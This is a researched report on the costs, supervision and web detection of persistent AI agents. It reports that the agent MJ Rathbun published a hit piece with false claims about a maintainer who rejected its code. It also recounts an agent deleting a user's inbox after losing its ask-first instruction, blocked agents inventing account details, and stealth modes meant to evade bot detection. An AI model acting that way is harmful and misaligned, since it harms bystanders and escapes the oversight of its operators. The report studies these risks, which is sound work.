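These assumptions are modest. Park and colleagues analysed two collections totalling about 18,000 recorded sessions of people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Sessions averaged 84 steps and 99,000 tokens in one collection, and 87 steps and 140,000 tokens in the other, or roughly 1,200 to 1,600 tokens a step.

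Caching cuts the bill sharply because providers charge less for stored text when the next call begins with it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) describes how Anthropic sets separate token prices for fresh input, output, cache writes and cache reads. On Haiku 4.5, writing to the cache costs $1.25 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.10. In the 40-call job, the provider writes 78,500 tokens to the cache once and reads back 1.89 million. This lowers the input cost from $1.97 to 29 cents and the total from $2.07 to 39 cents.

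In Yan and colleagues' 60 OpenClaw tasks, 99.1% of all tokens were input and 94.6% of the input came from the cache, very close to the 99% and 96% in the worked job. The imbalance between cached and fresh tokens can be much greater in a long run. One run in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used 185.4 million cached tokens and 1.2 million fresh ones.

The table applies the same two calculations to late-2026 prices. The last column assumes that each call follows the previous one within five minutes, which is how long Anthropic's standard cache lasts.

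| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Half-hourly wakes for a month | 40-call job without caching | 40-call job with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | $0.11 / $0.55 | $3.56 | $0.23 | $0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $32.40 | $2.07 | $0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $64.80 | $4.14 | $0.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $129.60 | $8.28 | $1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $324.00 | $20.70 | $2.45 |

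An agent on Haiku that wakes every half hour and does one such job a day would cost about $50 a month with caching, including a $5 server, and about $100 without caching.

Caching helps much less with idle wakes. The five-minute cache has always expired by the time a half-hourly agent wakes, so if the framework requests caching anyway, every wake incurs the 25% surcharge for writing a cache that is never read. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache that costs twice the input price to write. Using it with exactly the same opening text at every wake could cut the $32 to between $6 and $7. OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* suggests an interval of 55 minutes so that each check renews the cache before it expires. But any edit to the context invalidates the cached text after it, as Park and colleagues point out, so an agent that rewrites its memory file at every wake loses part of the discount.

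The other way to save money is to send less text. *TokenPilot* (2026) reports that trimming the agents' growing history cut the cost of a continuous stream of test tasks from $81.52 to $10.58. Park and colleagues found that agents in their benchmark runs later used only 27% of the text their tools returned. The framework also adds to the cost. Claude Code sends about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user's request. On 100 test tasks, a bare framework with no instructions and little more than a command line did about as well, while Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as the simple versions.

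A cheaper model can need more steps to finish a task, which offsets some of the saving. On one set of bug-fixing tasks in the same study, the average number of steps ranged from 8 to 63 depending on the model, and the larger models generally needed fewer. Luna's input price is one fortieth of Opus 5.5's, so Luna would usually still cost less per task, but by a smaller factor than the difference in price.

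### What people have paid

Notebookcheck, a technology news site, retells how one user's agent woke about 25 times in a night. Each wake used about 120,000 tokens and cost 75 cents, for a total of $18.75. That works out to $6.25 per million tokens, which matches Anthropic's rate for writing to the five-minute cache on models that charge $5 per million input tokens. So the user was probably paying a surcharge at every wake to store text that expired long before the next wake. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* mentions people losing $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat, which may include the same case. It also describes easily spending $50 a day on an expensive model, but getting very far with a $10 monthly subscription to a cheaper one.

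Unexpected spending seems to bother users more than high prices. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, found that complaints were mostly about spending users weren't watching. One user's agent sent more than 100,000 input tokens for a message that said only "test", even though the user had set an alert at 40,000 tokens and scheduled sessions to shorten the history. Without caching, 100,000 input tokens cost 10 cents on Haiku and $1 on Fable 5.1. Posts like these can't show how common the problem is, because people with unremarkable bills have little reason to write about them.

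Company-wide averages are steadier. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs businesses about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 a day. By the formula, an 85-call session on Opus 5.5 with caching costs about $3, so $13 would pay for four or five sessions, a plausible number for a day's programming. Those developers were mostly at their desks, though, so the averages may not apply to agents that run unattended overnight.

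The largest published bill is $1,305,088.81 for one month. Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, ran about 100 coding agents at once and used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents, similar to the last call of the 40-call job. The total was so high because each agent averaged a request every 34 seconds, day and night. Steinberger works for OpenAI, so the figure may reflect list prices more than what anyone paid.

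### Where scripts are still cheaper

Once its rules are written, a scripted bot costs little more to run than the price of its server, because each extra decision takes a tiny fraction of a second on a machine the operator already pays for.

The agent that checks the price of a bracket each morning might make two model calls per check. The first might use 20,000 input tokens and the second 22,500, since Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of output in total, that costs 4.75 cents a day at Haiku prices without caching, or $1.43 a month. Few people would pay a programmer for several days' work to save that. But if the manufacturer needed the price every minute, the agent would make 43,200 checks a month and cost about $2,050, while the script would still run on the $5 server.

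Language models have also made scripts cheaper to write. If a coding agent can write the price script in one 40-call job, the script costs between 39 cents and $2 and pays for itself by the second month at the latest. After that, the main expense is repairs. An agent watching 200 suppliers' pages would cost about $285 a month at the same rate, which may well be less than the cost of maintaining 200 scripts.

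A script that calls the model only when the text near the price has changed is often cheapest. If that happens twice a month, the model costs about 10 cents. OVHcloud says an action also belongs in code if someone else must be able to repeat it exactly the next day.

### What hardware a local model needs

Running the model at home removes the charge per token, but the model has to fit in the computer's memory. A model with 27 billion trained values takes about 54 GB at the usual 16 bits each. Quantization, which rounds the values to fewer bits, can shrink it to around 10 GB at 3 bits, with some loss of quality. The text the model is working on also needs memory.

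NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models with 4 billion parameters for graphics cards with 6 to 8 GB of memory, 9 to 12 billion for 12 to 16 GB, and 27 billion for 24 GB or more. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* reports satisfactory results from running a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 32 GB of memory in October 2026. It describes models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as fast but easily confused by anything complex. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended much more hardware in the spring of 2026. For a comfortable agent, it advised at least two top-specification Mac Studios or equivalent graphics cards, at about $30,000 or more, and described a single 24 GB card as enough only for lighter prompts.

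NVIDIA sells graphics cards, so it has a reason to be encouraging, and small models have improved since the spring. The kind of work is probably the more important difference. NVIDIA advises allowing at least 32,000 tokens of context, and preferably 64,000 or more. The 40-call job would fill 32,000 tokens at its ninth call and 64,000 around its thirtieth. Once the context is full, the framework has to summarise it and the agent starts losing detail. A 24 GB card is therefore reasonable for checking a page or sorting mail, but doubtful for long jobs.

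Speed matters less for an unattended agent than for a chatbot because nobody is waiting for the result. Tom's Guide estimates that a local agent takes three to four minutes to read a 50-page document and compare it with a calendar, while a cloud service takes 30 to 60 seconds.

Local models save less money than Tom's Guide suggests by putting their running cost at zero. A desktop computer that draws 100 watts on average uses 72 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $14 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is four times what the half-hourly wakes would cost on GPT-6-Luna. An operator who spends $50 a month on a remote model would need 50 years to recover $30,000 by switching to a local one, even with free electricity. At $50 a day, it would take 20 months. For light use, privacy or independence from a provider is a better reason to run a local model.

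Running a model locally also means losing the provider's safety filters. OpenClaw warns that small or heavily quantized models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email tricks a model into following it as an instruction. Some operators use a local model only for routine work. The Hugging Face post describes a setup that used Haiku by default and passed simple tasks to a local model, though choosing which model should handle what still needed attention. OpenClaw's documentation warns that even if only the heartbeats go to a local model, the main conversation may stay on that model afterward, and the owner's next message may then fail because the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window.

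## How much does a human still do?

The costs so far don't include the operator's own time. For a scripted bot, that time is often the largest expense, and the work continues after the program starts running.

### The work behind a scripted bot

A programmer first spends days writing a scripted bot's rules. Nobody can plan the later repairs, because they start whenever another company changes its site and somebody notices.

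A bot that posts on social media also needs accounts. Its owner registers them, confirms each one by email or phone, stores the passwords, and appeals or starts again when the platform suspends one. Posting takes almost no effort, since a program can send one template from 500 accounts within minutes. But if 300 people write back with different questions, the owner has to answer them by hand or ignore them. The owner of an account that posts about earthquakes can ignore them, but a fraudster usually has to answer, because few victims hand over money without some conversation first. The controller of a botnet has less to write, but still picks the targets and issues the commands.

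A persistent agent takes over much of this work:

| Task | Scripted bot | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A person | A person, often in a sentence or two |
| Working out the steps | A programmer, in advance | The model, during the run |
| Repairs | A programmer, after noticing the fault | Often the agent; a person if the agent fails or repairs the wrong thing |
| Answering replies | The owner by hand, or a fixed template | The agent |
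| Routine commands and schedules | The owner or controller | The agent, if the operator lets it manage its own scheduled jobs |
| Accounts and credentials | The owner | Mostly the operator, though an agent can renew some logins |
| Payment | The owner | The operator |
| Checking results and stopping the program | The owner | The operator, or nobody |

The operator's remaining tasks are mostly quick. Writing a goal takes a minute, and connecting the accounts and a payment card takes perhaps an hour, once. Checking on the agent and stopping it are easier to neglect, because an agent that works around each obstacle gives its operator much less reason to look at it than a script that breaks and produces nothing.

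### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Most of the published facts come from Shambaugh himself, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

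Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib's code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, opened one in response to a request for a small speed improvement. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the request for the improvement was labeled "Good first issue", which maintainers use to set aside easy work for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and he spent longer measuring it and writing it up than he would have spent making the change.

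A matplotlib maintainer closed the agent's pull request because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because the task was meant as a teaching exercise, which is wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and dependent on the machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". The agent also accused him of gatekeeping. According to AI Threat Watch's *Attacked by a Bot*, it had looked up his past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite, mixing real information with false claims. Shambaugh estimated,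 without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in places that linked directly to its article.

#### Fifty-nine hours

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, in one continuous 59-hour block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours in.

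Nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours, so software must have done most of the work. But the article accounted for only an hour or two of that time, and a person could have stepped in then. Shambaugh accepts in an interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time, but clearly not for all of it.

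#### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February in a post on the agent's website, and described the project as a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched it between models from several providers so no single company could see everything it did.

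The agent's main task was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to create scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions and answering comments, and to manage those jobs itself. It also had to blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually handed the decision back with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published. When the agent later reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

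The agent ran for six more days after publishing the article, and the operator has not explained why. It kept submitting code to other projects during that time. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

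The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. Its opening lines describe the agent as "a scientific programming God". The agent is instructed to hold strong opinions, work things out before asking, champion free speech and not stand down when it is right. The only firm limits are not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information. The file ends with OpenClaw's standard invitation to the agent to revise it as it learns who it is. Shambaugh mainly observes how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and it does not mention attacking anyone.

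#### Who wrote the article?

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

Much of his evidence that the agent acted on its own concerns speed and style. The agent already had a blog and could do everything through GitHub's command-line tool. It researched him and wrote consecutive posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts contained invented facts and had the mannerisms of AI-written text. The operator's later post rambles more, has spelling mistakes, and uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones. The agent also published an apology and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. Its original article stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no person was managing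 the site.

Shambaugh can't tell whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines in the personality file. "Your a scientific programming God!" reads like a person's typing, while many other lines read like a model's. The operator says they don't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. If the agent added them, this was instruction drift in the file that shapes the agent's behaviour in every session.

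The evidence that the operator directed the attack is mostly their opportunity and conduct. They could message the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They also waited six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and gave a half-hearted apology. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story started spreading. If the operator launched it, they would have had a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks strangers were probably responsible. The evidence for a human impostor is weaker. Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and people were known to pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

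Outsiders cannot check the operator's story. The personality file may be invented, the messages between operator and agent are not public, and GitHub's record shows what the account did but not what anyone told it to do. The agent's own statements don't settle the matter either, because it wrote that corrective guidance came only after the incident but seemed to say in the same comment that it had deployed itself.

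The 75% therefore depends partly on the word of the operator, who benefits from being believed. The activity record and the writing style, which don't depend on the operator, are good evidence that an agent wrote the article but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. Even if the operator did ask for it, that would have taken only one more short message.

It did make work for other people. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its report on the case after a reporter used AI that made up quotations from Shambaugh. Because the operator stayed anonymous, nobody could hold them to account, whatever the law allows.

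### How long agents run between interventions

The broadest measurements of how closely people usually supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The company timed each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

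The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, before that threshold fell somewhat. Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible for someone sitting at the screen.

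Anthropic also had a model classify why the agent stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and because it lacked credentials or access in 12%. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Even in a product for programmers, then, much of the contact was about goals and access, which the operator of a persistent agent also has to handle.

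These figures don't cover agents like MJ Rathbun, because the timings come from interactive sessions, where a person has recently typed something. Persistent agents usually reach the model through the provider's programming interface, where Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it could only classify individual tool calls, just under a million of them. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, which is an upper bound because the classifier sometimes detected people who weren't there. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Heartbeat checks on whether a system was still working were among the most autonomous calls and scored close to the minimum for risk, and much of what agents do alone is probably similarly routine.

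Newer figures point to much longer unattended work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May. If a working day is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of agent work a day, more than one person could watch. At their busiest, two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once.

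OpenAI's researchers have unusually easy access to the best models, so other users are probably some way behind. But Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports the same trend among the public. By early June, about half of the people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran more than one task at once on a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April.

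### Approvals that nobody reads

A person can approve every step an agent takes without supervising it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were surely harmless, so the rate alone proves little about whether people were reading them. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

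Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were asked to approve. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's auto mode, which checks each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through six that they had refused.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. Even so, the drop over a session looks like habit, and it would probably affect people working on their own projects too. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

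Auto mode still sometimes needs a person. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and in an overnight run nobody is there to answer. In the same test, auto mode missed about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole job before starting it. Users rejected 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections were probably a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people look more closely at requests that are rare and describe something they care about.

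One developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, in contrast, left it to deal with other people unsupervised.

### What length of task can an agent finish?

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how much it can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by how long a task would take a person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

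METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added much longer tasks for its November update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. An agent may need far less time than the person would.

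Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks. An earlier set of OpenAI's figures, covering January to July, also counted tasks completed with help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that set needed at least one human intervention.

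In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about practical work. Naam calculates that an agent that has to succeed 80% of the time can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's method are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for that, a factor of three or four remains.

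The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all the tasks in METR's original set, and that few of them include a penalty for mistakes. METR's update included some work that is harder to score, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

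### Does unattended work suit only low-stakes tasks?

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) collects the views of many practitioners on unattended agents in early 2026. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, considered agents fine for simple work where mistakes matter little, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting information. The consultant Bret Greenstein had let an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup from start to finish, but doubted that he would let one answer customer feedback while he slept.

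The main technical argument is that errors accumulate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that a system that gets 95% of steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If every error is fatal, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. By the same calculation, an 85-step session, about the average in Park and colleagues' recordings of coding agents, would succeed about 1% of the time.

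Late-2026 agents do far better than that. If OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks take around 85 steps, a 46% success rate without error correction would require about 99% reliability per step. The agents probably make mistakes more often than that but correct many of them. Anadkat's calculation leaves out these corrections, so it no longer rules out long unattended jobs.

The type of work now seems to predict whether an agent needs human help better than the length of the task does. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Monitoring is close to what persistent agents do all day, and the one assignment in five they didn't complete unaided matters because training runs are expensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims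 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. That is a bigger problem for an unattended agent, since its work may take effect before anyone checks it.

Stakes are also hard to judge in advance. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent sort email in a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she connected it to her real inbox, it lost her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting everything, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. MJ Rathbun's assignment, fixing small bugs in free software, also seems low-stakes, but the harm came from the agent's ability to publish anything on a website under its own name.

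An operator has to consider what the agent's accounts allow it to do, as well as its task. MJ Rathbun's operator could have let the agent write code freely but required approval for each new article, which would have taken perhaps a few minutes a day. The requests would have been fairly rare and easy to understand, like the plans that Claude Code users often reject. But this operator had set up the blog to avoid receiving messages, and might well have approved the article without reading it.

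## Can a website tell an agent from a scripted bot or a person?

Matplotlib's maintainers closed MJ Rathbun's pull request because they knew they were dealing with an agent. Most websites aren't told what a visitor is and have to infer it from the traces it leaves. In laboratory tests, researchers can now do this almost perfectly for agents they have already studied. Identifying agents is much harder on a live site, where they may be rare and keep changing, and most of the methods don't apply to an agent that never opens a browser.

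Most detection tools are designed to separate people from bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that two labels aren't enough to distinguish people, scripted bots and AI agents. The difference between an agent and a scripted bot matters to site owners. A railway company, for example, may be glad to sell a ticket to someone's agent but want to block a script that reserves seats for resale.

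### The older signals

The simplest clue is the user agent, an optional line in a web request where a program gives its name, such as "GPTBot". A site can refuse requests from names on a list, or publish a robots.txt file asking particular bots to stay away. Both methods work on companies that care about their reputation and on programmers who keep default settings. An agent in an ordinary browser usually sends that browser's name, so a list of bot names doesn't catch it. Some agents now sign their requests with a cryptographic key, which makes a name hard to forge but doesn't help identify agents that don't sign.

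A site can also check the IP address a request comes from. Scripted bots often run on rented servers, whose addresses belong to hosting companies, while people mostly browse from home, office and phone networks. Security companies keep lists of addresses that have sent spam or attacks. Checking the address still helps detect an agent on a rented server. But an agent on a Raspberry Pi at home has the same address as the rest of the household, so the address doesn't distinguish it from the people who live there.

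A site can catch a bot that posts one template from 500 accounts by searching for duplicate text. A language model words each post differently, so that search finds nothing. Looking for text in a model's style doesn't reliably separate agents from people, because many people now have a model draft their posts.

Other checks look for missing browser features. A simple scraper downloads a page's code but doesn't run the small programs in it, so a site can include one and see whether it runs. Bots that drive a real browser pass that test, but tools such as Selenium normally switch on a setting that marks the browser as automated. A site can also look for contradictions. When software opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and Chrome's list differs from a Python script's. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but sends a Python script's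 list probably isn't Chrome. Agents usually have a real browser with no missing features, but contradictions can still reveal them.

Scripts also tend to visit the same pages in the same order at the same speed. An agent's visits vary more, but it still operates the page through software, and its clicks, scrolling and typing don't look like a person's. Behavior has remained the most reliable of the older signals.

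CAPTCHAs worked because programs failed at tasks that people found easy, but language models can now do many of those tasks. Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page opens. One visitor barely notices, but someone scraping a million pages has to do a million calculations. Proof-of-work has never distinguished people from software, and it costs an agent little compared with running its model.

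### Nine defended sites and twelve tools

Fayolle and colleagues tested many of these defences in early 2026. They built ten versions of a small website with a clock, a menu and a form, left one undefended and put different defences on the other nine. A visit counted as successful only if the visitor submitted the form with a code the page had just generated.

The researchers sent twelve tools to the sites. Three were simple scrapers (cURL, wget and Scrapy), and three were browser-scripting programs (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The other six ran on language models: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Browser Use, Skyvern and Crawl4AI, which is closer to a scraper than the others. Several of the six ran with more than one model or mode, which made 16 set-ups in all. The researchers started 1,449 visits, including 40 they made themselves as the human comparison, and kept 1,383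 for analysis.

| Defence | How it works | Scripted tools that got through (of 6) | Agent set-ups that got through (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 5 | 16 |
| Name filter | Refuses listed user agents | 5 | 16 |
| Cloudflare's free bot settings | Block known AI crawlers and suspicious traffic | 6 | 13 |
| Anubis | Proof-of-work | 3 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visit without showing a puzzle | 3 | 10 |
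| Turnstile | Checks the browser, usually silently | 0 | 14 |
| Prosopo | CAPTCHA that the visitor has to solve | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combined | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's settings | Combined | 0 | 10 |

The older defences still work against scripted bots, since each combination stopped all six scripted tools. Prosopo combined with three other defences stopped no more agent set-ups than Prosopo alone. OpenClaw got through every defence with both models tested, and Claude for Chrome did so when running on Sonnet 4.5.

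Cloudflare's free settings probably work better than the number suggests. The researchers found that the bot-fighting feature blocked only traffic from known data centres, and their own requests came from a university. A scraper on a rented server would have been blocked more often.

Some agents also refused to solve puzzles, as opposed to trying and failing. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, citing its safety rules, and the researchers counted these as blocked. This protection comes from the model's training, so a website loses it if the operator uses a model without such rules. The models tested are about a year old, and current ones are probably better at the puzzles they agree to attempt.

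Blocked agents sometimes behaved oddly. Skyvern repeatedly reloaded the page or tried to open an account on the puzzle company's own website with made-up details. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at Turnstile, went to neighbouring test sites and clicked buttons there. Neither got in this way. A scripted bot would normally have stopped, so this behaviour is a clue that the visitor is an agent.

#### Getting in is not the same as going unnoticed

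The researchers also tested whether they could identify each tool by fingerprinting, which means recognising software by its technical traces or behaviour. They included the tools that no defence had stopped. They recorded the network address, the opening of the encrypted connection, and browser details such as version, screen size and number of processor cores. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this ten times with different splits, leaving out the simple scrapers, which are easy to spot.

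The address alone identified the right category in 59.6% of visits, the encrypted connection alone in 45.4%, and browser details alone in 93.1%. All three together identified it in 99.3%.

Agents hosted in the cloud were the easiest to recognise because their owners run them on standardised machines. ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores, a combination no other tool had. 88% of its IP addresses belonged to known hosting companies, which also helped identify it. Browser Use and Skyvern sent their cloud agents through dozens of networks with good reputations, and IP databases classed only 1% or 2% of those addresses as hosting. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome ran in a browser on the researchers' own laptops and opened connections the same way a person's browser on those laptops would, so only the browser details distinguished them from people.

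Browser Use and Crawl4AI both offer stealth modes meant to hide automation, but these often backfired. All five of the tools' ordinary set-ups passed reCAPTCHA, while none of the four stealth set-ups did. Stealth modes usually change only some of what a browser reports. This produces combinations that no real browser has, which can be easier to detect than the original signs of automation. Browser Use's stealth mode also sent its traffic from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, which its normal mode avoided. The stealth modes did help in a few other tests.

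The 99.3% figure calls for some caution because the researchers made all 40 human visits themselves, on the two Linux laptops that also ran the local tools. Sharing the machines was sensible, since it kept the classifier from succeeding just by recognising a different computer. But two laptops don't represent the range of phones, old browsers and office networks that real visitors use.

### How agents click, type and scroll

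Browser details are less useful when several agents run on the same computer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each through three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 recorded sessions. The researchers collected 418 browser features and 50 measurements of behaviour, then trained classifiers to name the agent or recognise a person.

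The classifiers were scored by F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names one. A perfect score is 1. Browser features alone scored 0.82, because three of the agents produced identical features when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour alone scored 0.9994, and the two together scored 1.

The agents behaved very differently from people. People move the pointer across the screen in a continuous path, but every agent in the study made it jump straight to the target at the moment of the click. Several agents put whole passages of text into a form at once. Those that typed letter by letter were much faster and more even than the students. Agents also scrolled in jumps.

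*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports tests on browsers controlled through Playwright, which many agents rely on. Together, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no pointer movement before them were enough to catch every agent, including those trying to evade detection. Using the same two measurements to sort visitors into agents, scripted bots and people was harder, with an F1 of about 0.93.

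Behavioural data takes time to collect, though. In Wang and colleagues' study, the classifier that combined browser and behaviour features stopped improving after about a minute, and the one that used behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes. A site could use these methods to stop an agent before it pays or posts, but not to keep it from reading the first page.

The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of bots that identify themselves. The other six finished the tasks. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven.

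That comparison favours their classifier, which was trained on those seven agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers, and about 23% of all websites use the company's services, so blocking customers by mistake would be costly. The researchers didn't test its paid product, which uses more signals. The result still matters to owners of small sites, who may well turn on the free setting and assume it stops agents.

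Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared agents, people and crawlers on one site. Six agents, some running on recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, each visited a set of seven pages 30 times. Thirty people did the same, and three ordinary web crawlers made 30 visits each. Request timing alone identified 85.7% of visits correctly, request headers 82.0% and the encrypted connection 76.7%. With behaviour on the page included, accuracy was 100%. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical headers and connections, but request timing usually distinguished them, as did their behaviour on the page.

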